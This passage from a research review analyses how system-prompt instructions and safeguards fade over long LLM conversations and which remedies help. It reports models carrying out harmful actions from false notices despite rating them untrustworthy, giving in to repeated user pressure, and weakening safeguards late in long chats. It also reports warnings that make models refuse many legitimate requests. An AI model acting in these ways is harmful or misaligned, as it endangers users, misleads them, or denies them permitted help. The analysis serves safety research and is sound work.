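Dilution can be slower than the simple arithmetic suggests because later tokens absorb information from the prompt, and the tokens after them can draw on that information. Xiang calls this relay. Beyond the first layer of an untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the prompt's trace that remained late in the text. Training weakened the relay, so trained models lost the trace faster than untrained ones.

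Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference. It holds if the attention scores stay within fixed bounds and the numbers entering each layer don't shrink to almost nothing. In the last of *L* layers, the difference is then at most

*C* × *P* × (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1) / *t*

where *P* is the length of the prompt and *C* is a constant that depends on the model. As *t* grows, the division by *t* eventually outweighs the logarithm. If the text after two prompts is identical, the difference between them must therefore approach zero, and so must its effect on the next token.

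The theorem might seem to prove that any instruction wears off, but the limit only becomes informative at enormous lengths. According to Xiang, *t* has to be much larger than *P* × e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the typical gap was 17 to 18. For a 26-token prompt, that gives

26 × e^17 ≈ 630 million tokens.

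At the one or two thousand tokens Xiang measured, the theorem allows almost any amount of fading, including none, so it doesn't explain the measured values of α. The large gap in scores would also allow a model to keep an instruction prominent, as in the example with 4.6 points.

The theorem also does not rule out an effect that survives in the text itself. When the models wrote their own continuations, a simple classifier could still identify from the words which of two languages the prompt had used, with 81% to 84% accuracy after 512 tokens. A model that starts in French continues in French partly because the text so far is French. An instruction can keep working this way after its direct influence has faded, if following it leaves visible evidence in the text.

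This trace is also very different from commitment. Xiang's prompts were ordinary sentences followed by text about something else. An unrelated sentence from a thousand words earlier doesn't help a model predict the next word of an encyclopedia article, so a good predictor would probably lose the trace. A rule against quoting prices needs to affect the model only when someone asks for a price.

Models can retrieve old information when a task calls for it. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules to remember, then included 400 to 800 words of distracting text in every user message. GPT-4o had all 12 right after about 140 turns, and DeepSeek after 200. But the models summarised the conversation as they went, which put fresh copies of the facts into the context, and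 the test measured recall more than instruction-following.

### Giving the prompt more attention

If dilution causes the fading, raising the prompt's attention scores should slow it. Xiang raised them by an amount that grew with the length of the text. At full strength, the boost would exactly cancel the dilution in a model whose attention scores were all equal. For comparison, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt.

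| Strength of boost | α, boost on the prompt | Rise in perplexity | α, boost on other text | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Quarter | 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.2% |
| Half | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| Full | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

These values of α come from a late layer of the trained Pythia-160m. The boost slowed the fading much more when it was applied to the prompt, which is good evidence that the fading depends on attention to the prompt. It also made the model worse at predicting text unrelated to the prompt, raising its perplexity. A version tuned separately for each part of the attention mechanism stopped the fading entirely but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

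Xiang then tested obedience in versions of Qwen2.5 trained as assistants. The system prompt told the model to answer only in French, and the model wrote 2,048 tokens. The version with 0.5 billion weights wrote entirely in French in 31% of cases without the boost and in 94% with it at half strength. The larger version improved from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the share of its outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Some of this was filler, because the test forced the model to continue after its story had ended.

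For the larger version, a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well as a growing one. This fits poorly with the dilution account, since a growing boost should work better if the instruction fails as its share of attention shrinks. Without a boost, 25 of 32 eight-turn conversations stayed in French throughout. With growing boosts of two strengths, 27 and 29 did, and with matching constant boosts, 27 and 28 did. These differences are too small to favour either kind. The safest reading is that small models follow an instruction better when it gets more attention, but the results don't establish whether length caused the shortage of attention.

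### Prohibitions and requirements in an agent's work

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested obedience in 12 models, most of them much larger, over 4,416 trials. Each model played an assistant debugging a web application. In the second turn, the user told it to read a policy file and acknowledge its rules. Three rules required an opening word, a closing tag and an incident number in every reply. Five others prohibited bullet points, headings marked with #, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

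The user then asked the model a few questions about the fault, and after that only told it to keep investigating. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules. The experiment had three versions, or arms. The first added nothing to the conversation, the second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools (about 10,000 tokens in total), and the third added 20 neutral descriptions of similar length. Gamage ran the third arm on only two models.

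Gamage recorded the results rule by rule for four models. The table shows the percentage of reports that kept a rule when the conversation had no added text, with about 30 reports at each turn.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
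| Mistral Large 3, incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5, closing tag | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral followed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. Over the same turns it always included the incident number and the opening word, and it included the closing tag at least 93% of the time. Gemma never broke any of the eight rules in this arm.

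The pattern is less regular than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points, with a smaller decline in Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks. The four models kept the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of reports. Qwen also broke a requirement, leaving out the closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. For Mistral, the test of whether the gap between prohibitions and requirements widened with depth gave *p* = 0.04. The *p*-value below 10⁻³³ that Gamage reports is for whether Mistral broke prohibitions more often than requirements overall.

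The other eight models have only a combined score, the share of reports that broke at least one rule. Of all 12 models, seven had a higher share at turn 25 than at turn 5 without added text, three had a lower share and two had no change, so fading is common in this task but not universal.

The ban on bullet points may have been the hardest to follow because a model normally uses them in a detailed report, whereas it can easily leave out "however". Requirements are also easier to follow in a long conversation, since every reply with the incident number is an example for the next one. Prohibitions lack this advantage because only a violation leaves a visible example. Gamage acknowledges that earlier violations may have encouraged later ones, but no trial tested this by replacing the model's replies with ones that followed every instruction.

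Gamage nevertheless attributes the decline mainly to dilution, but the content of the added text evidently mattered more than its length, at least in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral descriptions were about a quarter longer than the cloud tools, so they should have done at least as much damage if length were the cause. They caused only 38% as many extra failures as the cloud tools in Gemini, and none in Llama.

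Mistral's results also fit badly with an explanation based on length. At turn 5, the cloud tools raised the average context from about 2,600 tokens to 12,600, and Mistral avoided bullet points in 50% of reports instead of 73%. But from turn 10 onwards, the tools made no visible difference. Mistral averaged 37% with them and 34% without them, while 20 ordinary turns lowered its compliance by 53 points. In Qwen, by contrast, the tools cut compliance at turn 5 from 60% to 10%.

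Attention could still be involved, because a model gives higher attention scores to text that seems relevant to its task, and descriptions of cloud tools are relevant to debugging a web application. Xiang found a possible parallel in the trained Pythia models, whose late layers lost the trace of a prompt faster when the following text was coherent than when its sentences were in random order. If so, the attention an instruction gets depends on how relevant the other text seems, and can't be calculated from the length of the context. This remains a guess, because Gamage had no access to the models' attention weights. Even those might not have settled the matter, because Xiang found that trained models often give large weights to tokens that carry no information about the prompt.

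All eight rules concern formatting. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing credentials, but did not test whether a ban on revealing credentials fades as quickly. A model's safety training might support that ban, but it doesn't support formatting rules. The model also read the rules from a file, and it might have followed them better if they had been in a system prompt.

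Gamage recommends restating the rules at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. The paper's abstract presents this as a way to restore compliance, but Gamage did not restate the rules in any of the trials.

### Does the drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, did test reminders, and they dispute the idea that drift keeps growing. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that keeps to its goal. They describe its course from turn to turn with the equation

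*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

where *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, *g* is the systematic change, *η*ₜ is random noise and *δ*ₜ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The divergence settles where *g* is zero, if *g* is positive below that level and negative above it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g*(*D*) = 5 − 0.5*D*. Starting from zero, the divergence rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and levels off at 10. If a reminder lowers it from 10 to 6, it rises to 8 on the next turn and 9 on the one after. In this model a single reminder helps only temporarily, and keeping the divergence down requires regular reminders.

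In their more realistic test, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. In one condition, the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the customer's goal and character.

| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminders | Rating, reminders |
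|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The divergence stayed within a narrow range without reminders. Reminders lowered it by 6% to 12% and improved the ratings more clearly, by about 0.5 to 0.7 points. Restating a goal seems to help, though the models are old and the conversations were short.

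The evidence for an equilibrium is weaker. A model can differ from GPT-4.1 in style as well as in its understanding of the goal, and a difference in style would appear from the first turn. A flat line may therefore show only that the two models differ in style throughout.

To test whether something pulls the divergence back, Dongre and colleagues plotted each change against the current level. The slope was negative, meaning that high levels tended to precede falls. But independent random numbers also give a negative slope, of about −1, because a lower number usually follows an unusually high one. The estimates without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43.

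These estimates come from an eight-turn writing task in which later messages contradicted the original rules, for example by asking for a personal anecdote in a formal summary, so they don't test whether an instruction fades when nothing argues against it. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The slope behind the 17.6 estimate is so steep (−2.44) that the equation would produce growing swings instead of settling at that value.

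Even so, a decline in commitment has to stop somewhere, since a probability can't fall below zero. An obvious stopping point is the level the model would show without the instruction. For Mistral, that would be the share of reports it writes without bullet points when no rule forbids them, which Gamage did not measure.

### Roles that fade into the default

Luz de Araujo and colleagues did include models without the instruction, and their conversations lasted more than 100 rounds. The system prompt told each of seven models to play a fictional character, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user wanted help with ordinary tasks, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers copied every conversation up to each of ten points and asked the same test questions at the end of each copy.

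The roles faded as the conversations went on, and more so when the user asked for help with tasks. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from those that fitted the character and towards those the same models gave without a role. The researchers also found 41% fewer combinations of words that distinguished models with a role from those without one at the end of the conversations than at the start. Larger models lost less of their roles, but still lost some. The conversations stayed well within every model's context window, so the system prompt was still in the context.

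The models refused harmful requests more often over the same rounds. At the start, models with a role were more willing to answer such requests than models without one, but the difference had shrunk by the end. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about hurting someone at the start and refused it after 102 rounds. In the interviews, the models also refused harmless requests more often.

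Whether fading is dangerous therefore depends on what the instruction changes. If a role makes a model less cautious than usual, the model becomes safer as the role fades. But if a rule against quoting prices faded in the same way, the model would quote prices more often, because it would answer questions about them without the rule.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that dilution plausibly explains the fading. It can't be the only cause, because the type of conversation still made a difference after they controlled for the number of tokens. Interview questions call for the role each time, which may mildly remind the model of it, whereas a request for a recipe gives a model playing a vampire less opportunity to sound like one. Each plain reply then becomes an example for the next. The experiment had no scripted replies that stayed in character, so it can't distinguish a prompt losing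 influence from a model copying its own plain answers.

### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations and that its safety training can partly lose its effect as a conversation grows. The company's example is a user who mentions thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT may respond properly at first by recommending a hotline, yet much later in the same conversation it could give a reply that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

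Dilution of a prompt doesn't directly explain this, because the model learned the behaviour in training, not from a prompt. The change is also the opposite of what happened in the role-playing experiment, where refusals of harmful requests increased. The content of the conversations may explain the difference. Asking for recipes gives a model no reason to become less cautious, whereas a long conversation about despair may contain repeated requests, arguments and earlier replies in which the model partly gave in.

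*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models as of October 2025 remained over 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI based these conversations on real situations and selected ones where models were likely to fail, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. The result is therefore encouraging, though it covers only one subject.

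OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for noticing danger that emerges gradually, when no single message makes the risk obvious. Missing such a risk is a different failure from a fading instruction, because it can happen even if the model's safeguards are as strong at message 100 as at message 1.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions when they worked on their own for long periods, and that training one specifically to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't separate the effect of length from that of everything else that accumulates in a run. Still, the result fits how attention is calculated, since a growing context reduces an instruction's share of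 attention only if the model doesn't learn to score the instruction highly enough.

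## Which remedies that work on people also work on models?

Psychologists have tested several ways to protect people from repeated claims and persistent requests. Most are easy to try on a model, but they may not help even if the model has a similar weakness. Repetition raised truth ratings in only some of the small models that Bouleimen and colleagues tested, and a remedy that changes how people respond to a feeling of familiarity may not work on a model, which may have no such feeling. Each remedy therefore needs to be tested separately on models, and most tests so far have used a single false message rather than a repeated one.

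### Judging a claim at first sight

In the human data pooled by Ye and colleagues, repetition had an effect of only g = 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, when participants had judged each statement's truth at the first encounter. The effect was 0.42 when they had instead done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was.

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast with claims about invented brands. In the first experiment, participants only read the claims at first, and later rated repeated claims as truer than new ones. In the second, participants judged the truth of each claim as they first read it, and later rated repeated and new claims as equally true. Labelling 60% of the claims "Advertising" rather than 20% made no difference in either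 experiment.

One explanation is that judging a claim makes people use what they know, so they rely less on how easy the claim is to read. According to Ye and colleagues, this protection disappears after about two days.

The only direct parallel in models is a 2023 experiment by Griffin and colleagues, in which a truth rating in the first round also removed the effect, possibly because the model copied that rating. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the related question of whether judging a message first changes what a model does about it. They wrote 196 false notices asking the reader to enter a password, make a payment or change a schedule, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. A simulated user then asked the model to carry out the request with software tools. In most conditions, the model first rated the notice's credibility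 from 1 to 7. The table shows the percentage of requests the models carried out. In the two columns with a warning, a short message told the model to expect misinformation.

| Model | False, no rating | False, rating first | False, rating and warning | Legitimate, rating first | Legitimate, rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
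| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48 | 29 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

Asking for a rating first reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. The reduction was 27 points for passwords and payments but only 7 for schedules and other logistics, where the models often had no information showing that the notice was false. But the models often acted against their own ratings. Without a warning, they followed between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. Reminding them of their rating just before they acted reduced harmful actions by another 16 points on average.

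The remedy therefore partly works on models. But each notice appeared only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether an early judgement protects a model against later repetition. A written rating stays in the context word for word, so it might last longer than a person's memory of one, but it might also lose influence as more text follows. Recording a view before an argument seems to help less. Huang and Zhang found that adding a written reason to a model's earlier answer reduced the effect of a user's objection by only about 3 points.

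### General warnings

Warning people that some statements may be false did not reliably change the effect of repetition in the pooled data. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.34 with a warning before the first exposure and 0.44 without one, and at 0.38 with a warning just before the test and 0.37 without one. However, Jalbert and colleagues found that an early warning helped people who were only asked to read the statements. In many other studies, participants were already judging whether statements were true, so a warning may have added little.

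Warnings have a clearer effect on models, but they can also stop models from carrying out legitimate requests. In the experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, a warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, compared with an unrelated message of the same length. The warning was fairly selective in Gemma-2-27B, where compliance with false requests fell by 20 percentage points and compliance with legitimate ones fell by 7. In Gemini, the falls were 22 and 41 points. If one notice in ten were false, the warning would stop Gemini from carrying out 22 harmful requests and 369 legitimate ones in every 1,000 notices.

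The warning also made all five models better at telling false notices from legitimate ones in their ratings. This included Qwen3-14B, which still carried out nearly every request. A developer who checked only the ratings would have thought the warning worked on Qwen too.

More specific instructions have similar limits. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) told models to correct any false information in questions they could otherwise answer. Five models improved but remained 10% to 72% below their original accuracy, and Llama-3.2-1B did worse than without the instruction. Schuster and colleagues also had only partial success with an instruction to disregard repetition. Warnings can change what a model does, but there is no reliable result in people that could carry over to models.

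### Marking a claim as false

People respond much better to a sign that a particular claim is false. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was 0.43 without any such cue and −0.18 with one, meaning that participants who saw the cue rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

The type of cue seems to matter. An exploratory analysis gives −1.12 for feedback after a delay, −0.91 for immediate feedback, −0.73 for signs that the source is unreliable, −0.57 for phrases such as "it is unlikely that", and 0.04 for simple labels. These figures average about −0.7, so they can't be a breakdown of an overall effect of −0.18. They are probably differences from statements without a cue, which would mean labels had almost no effect. They also rest on few results, only two for immediate feedback and five for labels.

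A detailed correction can undo the effects of argument as well as repetition. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model with its safeguards removed argued for a conspiracy theory, and participants came to believe the theory more. They then learned that the model had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Afterwards they believed the theory less than they had before the conversation.

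A correction that comes after a claim doesn't fully remove the claim's effect on a model. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used short texts that say a meeting is on Thursday and then correct the day to Monday. In the control texts, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead, so the word still appeared but nothing needed correcting. In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were 1.8 to 10 times as high with the corrected claim as in the control. The models may still have nearly always chosen Monday, since even a tenfold increase only turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into 1 to 100.

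In six of the models, the old value still influenced the answer when the researchers stopped the answer from drawing directly on the original sentence, but not when they stopped all later text from drawing on that sentence. The correction apparently carried some of the information it was meant to replace, much as later tokens relayed a prompt's influence in Xiang's experiments.

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested how well a correction works after repeated pressure. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, more insistently each time, and then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman compared the wrong answer's probability after the withdrawal with its probability in a clean context. The test covered 14 combinations of seven open-weight models and two sets of 500 questions.

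| What happened after the pressure | Combinations fully restored, of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The user admitted having been wrong | 2 |
| A system message told the model to disregard the claims | 2 |
| The model checked its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the task's facts replaced the conversation | 12 |
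| The application removed the conversation | 14 |

Few cases met the strict standard for full restoration, but some that fell short still improved a lot. On one set of questions, pressure raised the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the wrong answer from 10% to 93%, and asking it to ignore the pressure lowered this to 11%. For Mistral-7B on the harder set, the same request only lowered the probability from 92% to 75%, compared with 9% in a clean context. Neutral conversations of similar length left no such effect.

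Shnaidman also removed the pressure step by step in five combinations where it had left a large effect. With the whole history in place and a request to ignore it, the wrong answer was 46 points more likely than in a clean context. Removing the most insistent turn reduced the gap to 41 points, and keeping only the mildest pressure still left 28 points, more than half of the original 46. The history also contained the model's own replies, and the experiment doesn't separate their influence from the user's.

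Evidence worked far better than a retraction. When Shnaidman kept the whole history but added a passage of trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. This is a best case, because the passage came from the benchmark's own answers and the model may have needed to do little more than copy it. Still, correction seems to work on models as well as people when it supplies the right answer. Just telling these models that the claim was false often isn't enough, though such feedback works well on people.

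### Naming the source

Models respond to cues about a claim's source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that they objected less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to the same kind attributed to a friend. But in an experiment by Schuster and colleagues, a second copy of a social media claim was enough to outweigh a government source, so source cues offer limited protection against repetition.

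The source a model says it trusts also doesn't reliably predict which source it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices in 195 cases. The two significantly matched in 139 cases and significantly conflicted in 38. Suspicious wording in the message itself had even less effect on behaviour. When Kanaan and colleagues added typical signs of a scam to 395 notices, the models rated the notices almost one point less credible but carried out only about 5 percentage points fewer of the requests.

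### Recognising persuasion

People who realize that a persuader is misleading them can become harder to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants answered a series of questions while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one answer to each. They followed its advice less and less often when it argued for wrong answers, but not significantly less when it argued for right ones. Those who stayed confident in the correct answer despite a misleading argument were also less likely to follow later advice. That analysis was exploratory, and such people may have been harder to persuade from the start.

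In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the same lesson on models and people. The lesson described 13 groups of persuasion strategies, including appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and how often they occur in fact-checked claims. The full version added that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Of the 749 human participants, 285 received a version of the lesson, and the others got a different briefing or none. Participants and models then rated how believable claims were from 1 to 7, and the researchers subtracted the average rating of false claims from that of true ones.

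The full lesson widened this gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points for GPT-4o-mini. In people it added only 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant, but it added 0.42 points on subjects unfamiliar to them. Participants didn't become more suspicious of true claims. A simple prompt to consider accuracy had no clear effect on people or GPT-4o-mini, though it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly.

The strategies helped Gemini only when combined with the reminder about style. On unfamiliar claims, the strategies alone cut the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because it rated true claims lower. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96 points.

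The large gains in models may have other causes too. GPT-4o wrote every false claim, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the models could partly have been detecting machine-written text by its style. The models also had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it, which could have helped by itself. The remedy appears to work on models when they judge single claims, but Guo and colleagues didn't test it against a user who keeps pressing the model.

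### Practice on weak arguments

Inoculation, which William McGuire developed in 1961, is the idea that people can learn to resist persuasion by first encountering a weakened form of it. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) explains that inoculation combines a warning that persuasion is coming with arguments or tools for resisting it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

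The evidence that inoculation works on people is mixed. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it made people better at telling true from false, but also a reanalysis of inoculation games which found that the games only made people more sceptical. In another study, inoculation against emotional language helped only when combined with a prompt to consider accuracy.

Kanaan and colleagues tested inoculation on models by adding its distinctive part, examples of misleading messages with refutations, to their warning. The examples gave no extra protection in any of the five models, even when they had the same form as the false notices. Llama-3.1-8B carried out 53% of the harmful requests with the warning alone and 62% or 63% with examples added, depending on the form of the examples.

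Some researchers also use the vaccine comparison for training. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on falsehoods labelled as such, which changes the weights instead of putting examples in the context. When Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to refuse false notices, the rate of harmful actions on real scams and false claims fell from 78% to 27% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B. Without the credibility rating first, the trained models still acted on 71% and 44%, respectively.

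### A pause or a different requester

Waiting does little to protect people from repeated claims. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect of repetition at 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day and 0.36 within the week, with no steady decline. The protection people get from judging a claim's truth early can also fade with time. A pause does work against the door-in-the-face technique, because the smaller request has to follow the refusal without delay, according to the human research that Jordan reviews. The foot-in-the-door technique can still work after days or weeks.

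A pause within one context has no effect on a model, because neither its weights nor the text in the context changes while the user is away. A message sent after a month gets the same distribution of replies as the same message sent after one second, unless the application adds something to the context, such as the date.

A fresh context, however, removes the exposure completely, which no pause can do for a person. Shnaidman reports that deleting the conversation restored 14 out of 14 combinations, but this result was close to guaranteed because deletion puts the model almost back in the clean condition. Neutral summaries restored most combinations but not all, and that result is more useful to a developer who needs to keep some of the conversation.

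Stored memories can also bring an old exposure into a new conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how models use what a system has stored about a user, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 98% to 100% of the benchmark's sycophancy tests. That figure alone doesn't show how much the memories contributed. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a simulated user reveals a personal habit in casual chat, and the system stores the chat as a memory. The paper tests whether that memory changes the settings an agent chooses in an unrelated professional task.

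Cutting old text may not be enough if later text already reflects it. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) had agents navigate a maze while seeing only their last six steps. A good or bad example in the first four steps still affected their scores over the next 60, even though all the agents started from the same place. This is probably because each step partly copied the ones before it, so the pattern continued after the agents could no longer see the original example.

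Changing the requester is another remedy that works on people against door-in-the-face but makes little difference to foot-in-the-door. According to Jordan's review, door-in-the-face backfires when a different person makes the smaller request, unless the first requester stays. In Jordan's own experiment on models, the same user made both requests, so this remedy remains untested on them. Researchers could repeat the experiment in a group chat, with a second named user making the smaller request in half of the conversations. To a model, the new person would be only a different name in the text, and some models might ignore it.

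| Remedy | In people | Closest test on models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging truth first | Nearly removes the effect of repetition, for about two days | 15 points fewer harmful actions on average | Partly; barely tested against repetition |
| General warning | No reliable effect in pooled data | Fewer harmful actions in four of five models, but also fewer legitimate ones | No reliable human effect to carry over |
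| Correction | Can reverse the effect | Retraction restored 2 of 14 combinations; evidence greatly raised accuracy | Only if it supplies the right answer |
| Source cue | Lowers belief, on few studies | Changes answers, but one repeat can outweigh it | Partly |
| Recognising persuasion | Small gain on unfamiliar subjects | Larger gain in two models | Yes for single claims; untested against persistence |
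| Weak examples in advance | Mixed results | No better than a warning alone | No, in one study |
| Pause | Works against door-in-the-face, not repeated claims | No effect is possible within one context | No; a fresh context can replace it |
| Different requester | Works against door-in-the-face | None | Untested |

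## What else protects a model's instructions over a long context?

Developers can edit the text a model works from, retrain the model, or use a program to block it from deleting files, none of which anyone can do to a person. The table groups these measures by what they change.

| Measure | What it changes | Influence it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the instruction | The newest text in the context | Length | Extra tokens every time |
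| Adding an example of obedience | The examples in the context | Examples and concessions | A few extra tokens per reply |
| Training | The weights | Examples | A training run, and some change in style |
| Checking actions | What reaches the outside world | All five, for the rules it covers | Writing the rules, and some blocked work |
| Summarising or restarting | The accumulated text | Whatever the new context leaves out | Lost information |

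### Restating the instruction

Gamage recommended restating rules every seven to ten turns but didn't test this, and Dongre and colleagues found modest gains from two reminders. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with four models. The system prompt told the model to play a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who chats with a friend about the school day for 28 messages. Four judge models rated each block of four messages on 18 symptoms, scoring each symptom from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

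The full reminder repeated the whole description of the student. The short one was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt. For the behaviour-specific reminder, a separate monitor model compared the latest symptom ratings with the earliest ones and wrote two to four sentences on what to correct. Reminders came either after messages 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the total symptom rating had moved about 4.3 points from its first value.

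| Reminder | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Slowing of the decline after message 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% figure excludes the steep fall before the first reminder. Over the whole conversation, behaviour-specific reminders cut the loss from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61%. That is still by far the best result, but the monitor worked from the same 18 ratings that the researchers then used to score the outcome, which gave these reminders an advantage. The ratings also can't distinguish drift from a change of subject, and even a real student with ADHD wouldn't show every symptom in every four messages.

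Adaptive timing was no better overall than a fixed schedule, although it usually triggered four or five reminders, full or short, instead of three. Adaptive reminders come only after the model has drifted. The result is convenient for developers because a fixed schedule needs no monitoring.

Each reminder had only a brief effect. With full reminders at fixed points, the total rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when a reminder came between them, and fell by an average of 5.2 points when none did. The second figure includes the steep early fall, so it exaggerates the contrast. The researchers removed each reminder after a single reply, so the experiment doesn't show how long one would work if it stayed in the context.

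### How long one reminder lasts

*ContextEcho* did leave its reminder in place. The benchmark measures drift in how a model talks about itself, which comes from training rather than a written instruction. It uses 57 long sessions, most of them coding work, from 29 donors. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it likes best. A judge model rated the answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for the usual reserved manner of an assistant. The control was meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. Drift was the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

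In one long session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points. But the size of the measured drift depends heavily on the judge. Across all the sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by 0.17 points according to the main judge and by 0.04 according to five judges combined.

The remedy was a reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once. It stated that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then gave an example of a correctly formatted one-line command. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3 on all five questions even when 20 exchanges separated the reminder from the question. In a larger test on Sonnet 5, scores were still near 3 about 100 messages after the reminder.

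| Added to the context (Claude Sonnet 5) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange of the same shape (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder and example, once | 2.91 |
| The instruction alone, stated twice | 2.99 |

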